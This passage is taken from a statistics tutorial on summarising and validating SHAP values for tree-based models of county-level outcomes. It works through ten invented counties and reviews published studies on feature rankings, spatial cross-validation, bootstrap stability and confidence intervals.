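Where the interaction matters, one more sentence is enough: "Of poverty's 14, 8 come from poverty alone and 6 are half of its interaction with smoking." To describe a change, the report should give the new prediction, as in "for a county with the same high poverty but low smoking, the model predicts 70". "Lowering smoking would prevent 30 deaths" and "smoking drives the county's death rate" are different claims, because they are about causes. The report should keep "to the prediction" close to "contributes", because many readers will otherwise take the 9 for a count of deaths.

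## Summarising the values over all observations

A national study covers about 3,000 counties, too many to read a waterfall plot for each, so researchers summarise the SHAP values over all of them. For the ten invented counties, the marginal values from the previous section fit in one table, which also gives the number of counties of each kind.

| Number of counties | Poverty | Smoking | Poverty's contribution | Smoking's contribution |
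|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | high | high | 14 | 9 |
| 1 | high | low | 6.5 | −13.5 |
| 1 | low | high | −18.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | low | low | −11 | −6 |

Each feature's values add up to zero over the ten counties. For poverty, 4 × 14 + 6.5 − 18.5 − 4 × 11 = 0. This always happens when the same observations serve as the background. A marginal value is an average of one-to-one comparisons, and swapping the two counties in a comparison reverses the sign of every contribution. For example, a county with high poverty and high smoking gets 25 for poverty and 15 for smoking when compared with a county where both are low, and the low county gets −25 and −15 in the reverse comparison. The sum over all counties includes every comparison in both directions, so the contributions cancel.

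### Ranking the features

Because the plain averages are zero, rankings use the average size of the contributions, the *mean absolute SHAP*:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\bigr|$$

This gives 12.5 deaths for poverty and 7.5 for smoking. The linear model fitted to the same counties in the first section gives identical averages, so a bar chart of them would not show that the tree has a large interaction and the linear model has none.

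The average also mixes how large a contribution is with how often it occurs. Suppose a yes-or-no feature applies in a share $p$ of the counties and, without interactions, adds $\beta$ deaths to the prediction in each of them. Its mean absolute SHAP value is $2p(1-p)|\beta|$. A hospital closure that adds 50 predicted deaths in 1 percent of counties scores 0.99, and a feature that adds 2 in half of the counties scores 1. Whitehouse and colleagues, who also derive confidence intervals for such summaries, name the mean squared SHAP value as the other common choice. On that measure, the closure scores 24.75 and the other feature scores 1.

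A ranking therefore depends on which counties are in the data. *Social Determinants of Health and Fentanyl Overdose Mortality Across US Counties* (Tiruwa, Ghimire and Shah, 2026) ranks 25 features of a boosted model of overdose deaths. Disability came first, followed by hypertension, smoking and lack of a vehicle. The ranking covers 975 counties. Another 1,368 were excluded because the authorities suppress counts below ten deaths. Of the 975 counties, 13 percent had no psychiatrist, compared with 65 percent of the suppressed ones. By the formula above, an indicator for having no psychiatrist would score about twice as high among the suppressed counties, even with the same effect on the prediction.

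With path-dependent SHAP values, the order of splits can change the ranking of the predictors. If the tree splits on poverty first, poverty scores 14.75 and smoking 6.15. If it splits on smoking first, poverty scores 10.25 and smoking 11.25, although both trees make the same predictions.

Researchers also use the ranking to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function on ring-shaped data that depends on two features, though one of them has a SHAP value of zero at every observation. This can happen because the marginal rule also evaluates the function off the ring, where they chose its values to make the contributions cancel. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately and computing the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. They prove that a small average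 on those rows justifies dropping the feature. A fitted tree ensemble is unlikely to produce exact cancellation by accident, but shuffling takes little compute.

### Beeswarm plots

A beeswarm plot has one row per feature and one dot per observation. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value and its colour shows the feature's value. Dots pile up where many observations have similar contributions. For the ten counties, the poverty row has one dot at −18.5, a pile of four at −11, one at 6.5 and four at 14. The hospital closure would appear as a few dots far to the right of a dense pile near zero.

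In the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the SHAP values of many medical tests have long tails, and the rare large values always raise the predicted risk. A test that ranks low on average can therefore be the main reason for one person's high prediction.

The tails can also attract too much attention. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) rightly prefers SHAP values and permutation importance to the scores built into tree software, but it treats a wider range of SHAP values as a sign of greater importance. By that rule, the closure would be 25 times as important as the common feature with the same average, because of 1 percent of the counties. The plot also doesn't show which dots come from the same county, as poverty's −18.5 and smoking's 1.5 do.

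### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Tiruwa and colleagues used such plots to report that predicted overdose mortality rises more steeply above certain levels of disability and smoking. A bend like this is a property of the fitted model, and if only a few counties lie beyond it, those counties alone may have produced it.

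With marginal values, the vertical spread of points at a given feature value comes from interactions. For example, poor counties have a SHAP value of 14 or 6.5 for poverty, depending on their smoking. If a feature has no interactions in the model, the points fall on a single curve, which Mayer proved to be the partial dependence curve moved up or down. Colouring the points by a second feature can show which interaction causes the spread. Path-dependent values can hide the spread because they don't reflect the interaction at all when the tree splits on smoking first.

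Changing a county's poverty can also change the contributions of other features, so the plot does not show the path the county would follow. For a county with high smoking, moving from high to low poverty changes poverty's contribution from 14 to −18.5, a drop of 32.5. The prediction falls by 40, because smoking's contribution also drops, from 9 to 1.5.

### Maps

Each county has its own SHAP values, so a researcher can map the contributions of one feature, such as the poverty rate. If the feature has no interactions, this map is the feature's own map on a new scale. Printing the two maps side by side is useful because only the differences between them show where the same poverty rate contributes different amounts.

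Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, warns against reading a map of SHAP values like a map of regression coefficients. Geographically weighted regression estimates a separate slope for each place, and a positive slope means that the outcome rises with the feature. A positive SHAP value can occur even when the outcome falls as the feature rises. For example, if higher income lowers predicted deaths, income has positive SHAP values in poor counties and negative ones in rich counties.

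Models of places often include longitude and latitude as two features. Ordinary SHAP values divide the credit between them, although neither identifies a place alone. Li's method, GeoShapley, treats location as a single player and writes the prediction as

$$\hat y=\phi_0+\phi_{GEO}+\sum_j\phi_j+\sum_j\phi_{(GEO,j)}$$

where $\phi_{GEO}$ is the contribution of location itself and $\phi_{(GEO,j)}$ is its interaction with feature $j$. A map of the interaction shows where the model uses a feature differently. The location term absorbs anything that varies by place and is missing from the model, so a large value may only mean that the researcher left something out.

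### Clusters

Clustering the counties by their SHAP values groups those with similar predictions for similar reasons. All the values are in the units of the outcome, so researchers don't have to decide how a dollar of income compares with a percentage point of smoking, and features that the model hardly uses carry little weight. Lundberg and colleagues grouped 2,000 people in census data this way, and the groups explained more of the variation in the model's output than groups based on the Saabas shortcut.

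Clustering SHAP values can recover known subgroups in simulated data. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) describes a class with two kinds of observation, one with a positive first feature and a negative second, the other with the signs reversed. The clusters separated the two, and a waterfall plot of each cluster's average SHAP values showed how they differed. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) reports that three classifiers agreed on such subgroups, but the clusters came from one model's SHAP values and were then applied to all three.

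The number and shape of the clusters depend on the algorithm's settings. In the ten counties, the two low-poverty groups merge first because their predictions are both 60. If the algorithm must then form two clusters, the county with high poverty and low smoking joins the low-poverty counties under average linkage, which compares groups by the mean distance between their members. Under complete linkage, which uses the largest distance, it joins the other high-poverty counties.

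The clusters also differ in predicted deaths by construction, because each county's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the baseline. If the model predicts well, recorded death rates will differ too, so a significance test on those rates adds no information.

A decision tree is easier to interpret for finding subgroups in which a feature works differently. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) report in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that unsupervised clustering of effect curves can mislead. They instead split the data by feature values so that as little interaction as possible remains inside each region. In the ten counties, the tree would split on smoking to separate the effects of poverty. High poverty adds 40 deaths to the prediction where smoking is high and 10 where it is low, and a county's smoking level determines which region it belongs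 to.

### Weighting by population

The ranking so far weights every county equally. Suppose the one county with high poverty and low smoking has ten times the population of each of the others. Weighting the average by population gives 9.7 for poverty and 10.3 for smoking, which reverses the ranking. Weighting the background data as well gives 6.7 and 8.8.

As with the background data, the unweighted version suits a study of places, while the weighted version describes where the typical resident lives. If the summary is weighted but the background is not, each resident's county is compared with the typical county.

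Weights can also be used in a third place, when training the model. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) compared XGBoost models trained with and without survey weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to be sampled. When the evaluation was also weighted, the weighted model scored slightly higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The paper advises researchers who can make only one change to weight the evaluation. The experiment measured accuracy, not SHAP values, but prioritising the weighted average also makes sense for a SHAP ranking, since it takes one line of code and no retraining.

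### Groups of features

A model may represent a broad concept such as health with one feature or several. Tiruwa and colleagues' model has nine features for health behaviours and chronic conditions, including separate ones for depression, poor mental health and poor sleep. Closely related features share the credit, so each can rank low even if the concept matters a lot. Li notes that random forests tend to spread importance over correlated features, whereas in XGBoost one of them may dominate.

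To rank a group of features, researchers should add their SHAP values within each county before taking absolute values. For poverty and smoking together, the sums are 23, −7, −17 and −17 for the four kinds of county, and their mean absolute value is 18.4. Adding the two bars instead gives 20, which is too high because the contributions partly cancel in two of the four kinds of county.

The alternative is to treat the group as a single player, as Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) do in *groupShapley*. They prove that the group's value equals the sum of its features' separate values if the model does not combine features from different groups and the groups are statistically independent. For marginal values, the first condition is enough. When the model does combine features from different groups, the results can differ a lot. In the earlier example of a prediction that rises by 12 only when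 three features are all known, each feature gets 4, so the values of any two add up to 8. If those two are treated as one player, the pair gets 6 and the third feature gets 6.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. Grouping by meaning is usually easier to defend in social research, provided the researcher fixes the groups before seeing the ranking.

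A single variable such as region may be coded as several columns of zeros and ones, each with its own SHAP values. Suppose a model without interactions adds 12 deaths in the South, adds none in the Midwest and subtracts 6 in both the Northeast and the West, and each region has a quarter of the counties. Region's mean absolute SHAP value is 6. Plotted as four separate columns, it appears as bars of 4.5, 2.25, 2.25 and 0, all shorter than the bar of a feature that scores 5. Adding the columns' SHAP values within each county before taking absolute values gives the correct 6, while adding the bars gives 9.

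If region interacts with other features, even the sum of its columns' values within each county generally differs from region's value as a single player (see the section on computing the values). For conditional values, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) showed in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that the sum can have the opposite sign from the variable's true value, and that the coding also changes the values of the other features. For marginal values, *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* recommends the Owen value. It averages only over orders in which each variable's columns enter consecutively, so the columns' values add up to the variable's value as a single player.

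### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A *partial dependence* curve shows the average prediction when every county is given the same value of one feature and keeps its other values. In the ten counties, the average is 60 when poverty is set to low and 85 when it is set to high. The marginal value function gives these same results for poverty alone, so the curve contains only the feature's main effect, while a SHAP value also includes a share of the interactions. Liu and colleagues give the example $f=x_1+2x_1x_2$. If the features are independent with mean zero, the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is the straight line $x_1$, while the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1+x_1x_2$, which includes half of the interaction.

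Drawing one line per county instead of the average gives *individual conditional expectation* curves. In the example, the line rises by 40 for counties with high smoking and by 10 for the others. These curves are better for showing how predictions would change with a feature. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) also found them easier to read than SHAP dependence plots, whose colours became too crowded when the interactions were complex.

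Like marginal SHAP values, partial dependence relies on combinations of feature values that may hardly exist, such as poor counties with few smokers. *Accumulated local effects* reduce this problem by making only small changes to the feature values of real counties. If the tree splits poverty at 20 percent, the method takes the counties with poverty between, say, 18 and 22 percent, predicts each one's death rate at both ends of that interval with its own smoking rate, and averages the differences. It repeats this for every interval and adds up the averages. If a quarter of the counties near the cut-off have high smoking, the curve rises by ¼ × 40 + ¾ × 10 = 17.5 deaths, whereas the partial dependence curve rises by 25. Accumulated local effects are therefore the safer average curve for strongly correlated features, but they need enough counties in every interval.

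### Permutation importance and other measures of error

Mean absolute SHAP does not use the recorded outcomes, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. If we shuffled the recorded death rates among the ten counties and kept the same tree, poverty would still score 12.5 and smoking 7.5. A feature can therefore rank high even if the model used it only to fit noise.

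*Permutation importance* measures how much the prediction error grows when the values of one feature are shuffled:

$$FI_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]$$

Here $L$ is the error, such as the squared difference, $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ is the other features. With the shuffled death rates, this measure would be negative on average for both features. Two related measures also use the outcomes. Refitting the model without a feature shows how much accuracy the other features can recover. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's whole reduction in error among the features.

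If the recorded rates equal the tree's predictions, the measures for the ten counties are as follows. The last three are in squared deaths per 100,000.

| Measure | Poverty | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Permutation importance | 425 | 225 |
| Increase in error after refitting without the feature | 136 | 72 |
| SAGE, marginal rule | 230.5 | 130.5 |

Refitting gives much smaller numbers than shuffling, because a refitted model can partly use smoking in place of poverty. A health department deciding whether to keep paying for a survey question should refit. Permutation importance measures how much an existing model's accuracy relies on a feature, and researchers should compute it on counties outside the training data.

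Importance measures seldom agree this way on real models. Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest to daily bike rentals, and permutation importance and refitting ranked the leading features differently. Neither ranking was wrong, because no single score can show both whether a feature is related to the outcome and whether it adds information beyond the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for these measures, notes that a high score does not imply a causal effect.

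Correlated features can distort permutation importance as much as they distort marginal SHAP values. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, two features are always equal, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts $x_1-x_2$, which is always zero. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so the feature seems important. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, each also has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.8. Refitting the model without $x_1$ would not increase the error.

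## Testing whether the model and its contributions hold up

SHAP values add up to the prediction whether or not it is accurate. They also describe only one fitted model. A slightly different sample of counties could have produced a model that makes the same prediction for a county but divides it differently between poverty and smoking. Researchers should therefore check the model's accuracy first, and then refit it to see how much the contributions change.

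### Accuracy on held-out counties

The usual measure of accuracy is the share of the variance in recorded outcomes that the predictions explain,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded rate of county $i$ and $\bar y$ is the mean rate. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than the mean, and negative for a model that does worse.

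A tree ensemble's $R^2$ on its training data is a poor guide to how well it predicts new data. *Nonlinear and inequality-related heterogeneity in green cooling across Chinese urban agglomerations* reports random forests with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.96 on the training data but only 0.33 to 0.70 on held-out data. When a forest has overfitted this badly, the SHAP values of a training observation partly explain how the forest memorised that observation. Cross-validation avoids this problem. The researcher divides the counties into five or ten groups, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. Computing SHAP values for each held-out fold in the same run gives every county contributions from a model trained without its death rate.

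### Neighbouring counties

Cross-validation with random folds overstates a model's accuracy when neighbouring places resemble each other. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (Ben-David, 2026) modelled the share of households that did not mail back their 2010 census form in 71,076 US census tracts. The errors of a linear model with 25 tract characteristics clustered strongly on the map, with a Moran's I of 0.399. This index is near 0 when neighbours' errors are unrelated and near 1 when they are almost the same. With random folds, most held-out tracts border tracts in the training data. Among the leading models that used information about neighbouring tracts, the one that fitted the full data best made the worst predictions when whole regions were held out.

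A tree ensemble can benefit from this even without coordinates. A particular mix of income, age structure and population density can identify a region such as the Mississippi Delta, and a deep tree can then predict a county's death rate from those of the region's other counties. The SHAP values then attribute to income and density what may be a regional difference. A spatial test is therefore useful even to researchers who have data on every county and don't plan to predict new ones.

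*Spatial cross-validation* holds out whole areas instead of scattered counties. For a study of norovirus at 152 sewage treatment works, *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) divided the map into grid cells about as wide as the distance over which concentrations at different sites are similar, then assigned whole cells to ten folds. County studies can hold out states or census divisions instead. According to *A tiered spatial validation workflow for geographic prediction models*, no single design is correct for every study, because holding out a grid cell, a state or an external region tests the model for a different use.

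Rows can also be related because they describe the same place. *Dynamic Spatial Bayesian Machine Learning Model* (2026) has data on 15 cohorts in each of 2,241 US counties. A random split of the rows put 2,325 counties in the training data and 2,244 in the test data, so nearly every test county also supplied training rows. Splitting by county avoids this overlap, with 1,792 counties for training and 449 others for testing. Monthly data and surveys that interview people more than once can have the same problem.

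*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports an objection to spatial folds from Wadoux and co-workers, who argue that researchers should not aim for independent folds because holding out whole areas forces the model to extrapolate. If the held-out areas are further from the training data than the places where the model will be used, the estimated error is too high. The same paper finds random folds adequate when the training sites are a random sample of the whole map. A county study can report the error from both random and spatial folds. Ben-David interprets the gap between them as a measure of how much a model relies on neighbours.

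### Comparison with a linear model

Without a linear model for comparison, readers can't tell whether the ensemble predicts well enough to justify giving up coefficients. *From static supply to time-weighted path-based dynamic blue-green exposure* fitted four models to walking records from Tianjin, China, and tested them on the same folds.

| Model | $R^2$, random folds | $R^2$, spatial folds |
|---|---|---|
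| Random forest | 0.114 | 0.051 |
| XGBoost | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| LightGBM | 0.084 | −0.003 |
| Linear regression | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The forest seems to explain four times as much as linear regression with random folds, but with spatial folds its lead is 0.022, and each model's results vary between folds by about 0.025. The two boosted models do worse than the regression. In such a case, readers would learn almost as much from coefficients with standard errors as from SHAP values.

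A model's lead can be real even when it is smaller than the variation in error between data splits. In *Dynamic Spatial Bayesian Machine Learning Model*, the best model's error was 0.0306 and its closest competitor's was 0.0322. That gap was smaller than the variation from one split to the next, but the best model had the lowest error on every split tested. Because a difficult split raises the errors of both models, researchers should compare them split by split.

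### Features that contain part of the outcome

A model can be accurate for a trivial reason. Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, give the example of predicting revenue from average price and sales volume, where SHAP ranks price highly only because revenue is price times volume. In a simulation, they removed such pairs before ranking possible drivers with a combination of eleven methods, and the share of real relationships at the top of the list rose from a third to 100 percent.

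Social data contain many less obvious cases. A county's life expectancy is calculated from its death rates, so it can't help to explain them. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) removed 23 features on internet subscriptions before predicting who has broadband. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) predicted whether medical supplies travelled by air or surface, and left out freight cost because it reflects the mode already chosen. A very high $R^2$ together with one dominant SHAP bar is a warning sign. The simplest test is whether the feature's value could be known without knowing the outcome.

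### When the model explains 40 percent of the variance

The predictions for the ten counties have a variance of 361. If they explained 40 percent of the variance in the recorded rates and were right on average, the recorded rates would have a variance of 361 / 0.4 = 902.5. The errors would have a variance of 902.5 − 361 = 541.5, or a standard deviation of 23.3 deaths. That is about as large as the entire 23 deaths that poverty and smoking share in the county where both are high, so the contributions would do little to explain why that county's recorded rate is high.

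The 40 percent is the share of variance the model explains, not the share of the contributions that is correct. Part of the unexplained variance may be chance, which no model can predict. If each county had 30,000 residents, an average rate of 77 would mean about 23 deaths, and random variation in that count would add about 257 to the variance of the rates. The model would then explain 361 of the 646 that is not chance, or 56 percent. The remaining 285 would come from missing features or a badly fitted relationship, and correcting either could change the contributions.

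Simulations show that models can estimate features' contributions well even when the outcome is noisy. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, generated outcomes in which about 80 percent of the variance was noise, so even a perfect model would have an $R^2$ of about 0.2. Every method they tested recovered the features' true contributions better as the sample grew, although random forests remained poor even with large samples. *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025) used simulated outcomes with known effects across US counties. The random forest was less accurate than the other models and recovered the effects less well.

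A study with a low $R^2$ can therefore still describe average patterns across many counties, provided the model beats simpler ones on held-out areas.

### Refitting on resampled counties

The ten counties illustrate how much the sample can affect SHAP values. Suppose their recorded rates equal the tree's predictions. In a *bootstrap*, the researcher repeatedly draws ten counties at random with replacement, grows a full tree on each draw, and explains the county with high poverty and high smoking against the original ten. That county's SHAP values depend on whether the draw includes two particular counties.

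| County missing from the draw | Share of draws | Poverty's contribution | Smoking's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 14 | 9 |
| High poverty, low smoking | 24% | 20 | 0 |
| Low poverty, high smoking | 24% | 2 | 17 |
| Both | 11% | 20 or 0 | 0 or 20 |

All of these trees predict 100 for the county. Without the county that has high poverty and low smoking, the draw contains no evidence that smoking matters among poor counties, so the tree splits only on poverty. Without the county that has low poverty and high smoking, the tree splits on smoking first and predicts 100 wherever smoking is high. If both are missing, the poverty and smoking columns are identical and the software picks one to split on. The other 1 percent of draws include no counties from one of the two large groups.

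A report on this county should give poverty's contribution as 14, with a range of 0 to 20 over the refits. The sum of the two contributions varies much less, from 19 to 23 across the four rows. When refits split the contribution of closely related features differently, the sum is more reliable than either feature's value alone.

For real data, the researcher should keep the same background data and explain the same counties in every refit, so that only the model changes. After 50 or 100 refits, the researcher can report the range that covers the middle 90 percent of each county's values, and the share of refits in which a contribution kept its sign. Neighbouring counties resemble each other, so it is better to draw whole states or blocks than single counties. Some refits should also use other settings, such as shallower trees, if these give about the same error on held-out counties.

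Changing only the random seed may not test a model's stability. By default, XGBoost uses all rows and all features for every tree, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) confirm in *The Attribution Impossibility* that 50 models trained this way with different seeds gave identical rankings. Their short program for testing stability sets only the seed, so with XGBoost's defaults it would fit the same model 25 times and report no instability. To get variation, researchers have to resample the rows or let each tree use a random part of the data.

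A quicker approach, from *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), avoids refitting. It adds a few imaginary observations to a tree's leaves and calculates how far the SHAP values could move. A leaf with one real county changes far more than a leaf with a hundred. The exact calculation so far works only for single trees.

### Correlated features

Caraker and colleagues explain why it can be impossible to rank two correlated features reliably. Suppose poverty and unemployment are equally related to the outcome and to every other feature. Then for every accurate model that relies more on poverty, an equally accurate one relies more on unemployment. Unless the two features are ranked as tied, their order will either follow the fitted model and change from one refit to the next, or stay fixed and be wrong for some models.

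Boosting increases the imbalance within each model. The feature that happens to be chosen for the first split takes most of the signal the two share, so later trees have less left to fit with the other feature. For trees with a single split, Caraker and colleagues found that the favoured feature's importance was about $1/(1-0.64\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This ratio is about 2 at a correlation of 0.9. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

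In a simulation, 20 features formed four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 between features in the same group. In 48 percent of pairs of refits, the two models ranked two features from the same group in opposite orders, almost the 50 percent expected by chance. For features from different groups, this happened in less than 2 percent. In medical measurements of breast tumours, two nearly identical size measurements (correlation 0.98) also swapped order in 48 percent of pairs of refits. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2 percent, because one was clearly more important. Correlation therefore makes rankings unstable mainly when the features are about equally important. A dataset of 32,581 loans had no unstable pairs, although some features had a correlation of 0.86.

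On the tumour data, 162 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10 percent of comparisons when each refitted model had its own test set. The number fell to 102 when all models shared a test set, so part of the instability in the first figure came from averaging over different patients. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

Contributions for one person or county are usually less stable than averages. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on simulated loan applications with five correlated income features and compared the main reason for each refusal. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found similar instability in feature rankings for the Framingham heart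 study. Two blood pressure measurements ranked highest in one model of an ensemble and near the bottom in others.

The most important features differ even more between kinds of models. Balfaqih and Arief fitted six models to 5,964 shipments, each on 20 random splits, and compared their five most important features. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share four of five features score 0.67. Refits of the same model scored 0.80 on average for boosted trees, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for the least stable neural network. Different models averaged only 0.44, roughly equivalent to sharing three of five features, although their accuracies were all within four percentage points. Much of the credit went to the destination country in the linear model, and to the shipment's size, weight and price in the tree ensembles.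 Some of the variation between refits may come from the method, because the study explained only 100 shipments per model and split, with 25 background observations.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the importance scores of at least 25 models. Their evidence on real data is weaker than it looks. The two tumour size measurements still swapped places in 45 percent of comparisons between averages of 10 models, and in 30 percent between averages of 25. With averages of 50 models the figure was zero, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was only one average and nothing to compare it with. Averaging is still worthwhile because it reduces the influence of any one fit. By linearity, averaging each county's SHAP values over 25 models gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages their 25 predictions, as long as the background is the same.

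They also propose a test for ties, which divides the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error over the refits and treats a result below 1.96 as a tie. But the standard error shrinks as the number of refits grows, so a result above 1.96 does not mean the order is stable. By their formula, with 25 refits and a result of exactly 1.96, about 35 percent of single models would reverse the order. Reporting how often the order changed across refits is simpler and safer.

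### The fitted model and the true relationship

Poverty's contribution of 14 is exact for the tree fitted to the ten counties, so a confidence interval for it would make no sense. But researchers usually want to know about the *true regression function* $\mu_0(x)$, the average death rate of counties with features $x$ in the population from which the data came. The 14 is only an estimate of the corresponding SHAP value for $\mu_0$.

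The range across refits shows how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, but every refit may share the same error. If the trees are too shallow to capture a steep rise in deaths at high poverty, all 100 refits will understate poverty's contribution and agree closely with one another.

### Confidence intervals for averages

Whitehouse and colleagues show that the average size of a fitted model's SHAP values is a biased estimate of the average size of the true ones. If regularisation shrinks all of poverty's contributions by 10 percent, the mean squared SHAP value is 19 percent too low, however many counties go into the average. A feature with no real effect gets a mean absolute SHAP value above the true value of zero, because the model fits some noise to it and absolute values can't cancel.

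These errors shrink as the sample grows, but usually more slowly than the sampling error of an average, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. An interval based only on the spread of the SHAP values would therefore narrow around an incorrect value.

Their corrected estimator adds two terms that cancel the largest part of the bias. For the mean squared SHAP value of one feature, it averages the following expression over all pairs of observations:

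$$\hat\phi(X)^2+2\hat\phi(X)\bigl\{\hat\psi(X,X')-\hat\phi(X)\bigr\}+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr\}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the fitted model, $\hat\phi(X)$ is the estimated SHAP value for one observation, and $\hat\psi(X,X')$ is the feature's contribution when that observation is compared with only one other, $X'$, whose recorded outcome is $Y'$. The second term corrects errors in $\hat\phi$. The last term uses the other observation's residual to correct errors in $\hat\mu$. The researcher fits $\hat\mu$, $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\alpha$ on one part of the data and calculates the average on the rest. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

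The weight $\hat\alpha$ depends on how common a combination of features would be if the features were independent, divided by how common it is in the data. For high poverty and low smoking, this ratio is (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 2.5, and for high poverty and high smoking it is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. Errors on rare combinations therefore get more weight, which makes sense because marginal SHAP values use the model's predictions for those combinations more often than they occur in the data. The theory requires that these ratios don't become too large, and it generally fails if the marginal rule uses combinations that can't occur. This is a serious limitation for data with many strongly correlated features.

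The correction breaks down for the mean absolute SHAP value because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which is smooth at zero and almost equal to $|\phi|$ elsewhere. The parameter $\beta$ has to grow with the sample size, fast enough for the approximation error to disappear but more slowly than the square root of the sample size. If a feature is irrelevant, the estimated standard error tends to zero, so they set a minimum for it, which can make the interval wider than necessary.

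Whitehouse and colleagues' simulations test a related method that estimates the SHAP values themselves, not the confidence intervals. They used five features, neural networks instead of trees, and samples of 500 to 20,000 observations. As the sample grew, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 to 0.141 with the correction and all the data used for both steps, and from 1.745 to 0.288 without the correction and with the data split in half. Because the use of data also differed, the whole gap can't be attributed to the correction, although Whitehouse and colleagues report that it consistently improved accuracy. The test also favoured the correction because the simulated features were normally distributed, as the correction assumed.

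The theory also assumes independent observations, and neighbouring counties are not independent. For county data, the intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow.

### Intervals for one person or county

An interval for a single observation is harder to obtain because few other observations resemble it. Whitehouse and colleagues describe a method by Miftachov and co-workers that smooths over similar observations. The method requires smooth SHAP curves, and its precision improves more slowly than that of an average as the data grow. Morzywolek and co-workers provide inference for a simplified version of the curve, but not for the curve itself.

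Spadaccini and colleagues built a model for epidemiology, RuleSHAP, that produces such intervals directly. It is a linear regression with extra yes-or-no terms:

$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k r_k(x)+\sum_j b_j x_j$$

Each rule $r_k$ is a condition from a tree, such as "age above 52 and female", and equals 1 for people who meet it and 0 for everyone else. The model has around 10,000 terms, so a Bayesian prior shrinks most coefficients to nearly zero. It shrinks rules and linear terms separately, because useless rules could otherwise push out a real linear effect.

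Using the same outcomes to find the rules and to estimate their coefficients would make the rules seem more certain than they are. RuleSHAP therefore fits a first forest, adds random noise to its predictions to create artificial outcomes, and takes the rules from a second forest trained on those. The Bayesian regression then produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. For each set, the software calculates every person's marginal SHAP values, and the middle 95 percent of the results is that person's *credible interval*.

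Spadaccini and colleagues fitted the model to 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a Dutch health study, to predict blood pressure and cholesterol. They added four noise features as a check, and none had contributions that differed significantly from zero. But smoking significantly lowered predicted blood pressure, as it also did in a linear regression. They cite a suggestion that blood pressure readings are systematically wrong for smokers, which a credible interval would not account for.

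In 100 simulated datasets at each of three sample sizes, RuleSHAP gave significant contributions to noise features less often, and to real features more often, than two other Bayesian tree methods. With small samples, it missed a purely curved effect that the forests picked up. A fit took about six hours for 1,000 people and almost five days for 5,000, so 3,000 counties would take roughly two days. Fewer simulation steps would shorten this and would usually be enough.

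In economics, Andreas Joseph of the Bank of England proposed a simpler test in 2019, the *Shapley regression*. The researcher computes SHAP values for observations outside the training data and regresses the recorded outcome on them, with one column of SHAP values per feature:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\,\phi_j(x^{(i)})+\varepsilon_i$$

A coefficient of 1 means that the feature's contributions match the recorded outcomes in size. If the coefficient does not differ significantly from 0, the contributions may be noise. If the recorded rates of the ten counties equalled the predictions, both coefficients would be exactly 1. The test is easy to run with ordinary software and gives standard errors that economists are familiar with. It checks whether a feature's contributions are related to the outcome across all observations, but gives no interval for the contribution in any single observation.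 When the columns of contributions are strongly correlated, their coefficients are imprecise, as in any regression.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

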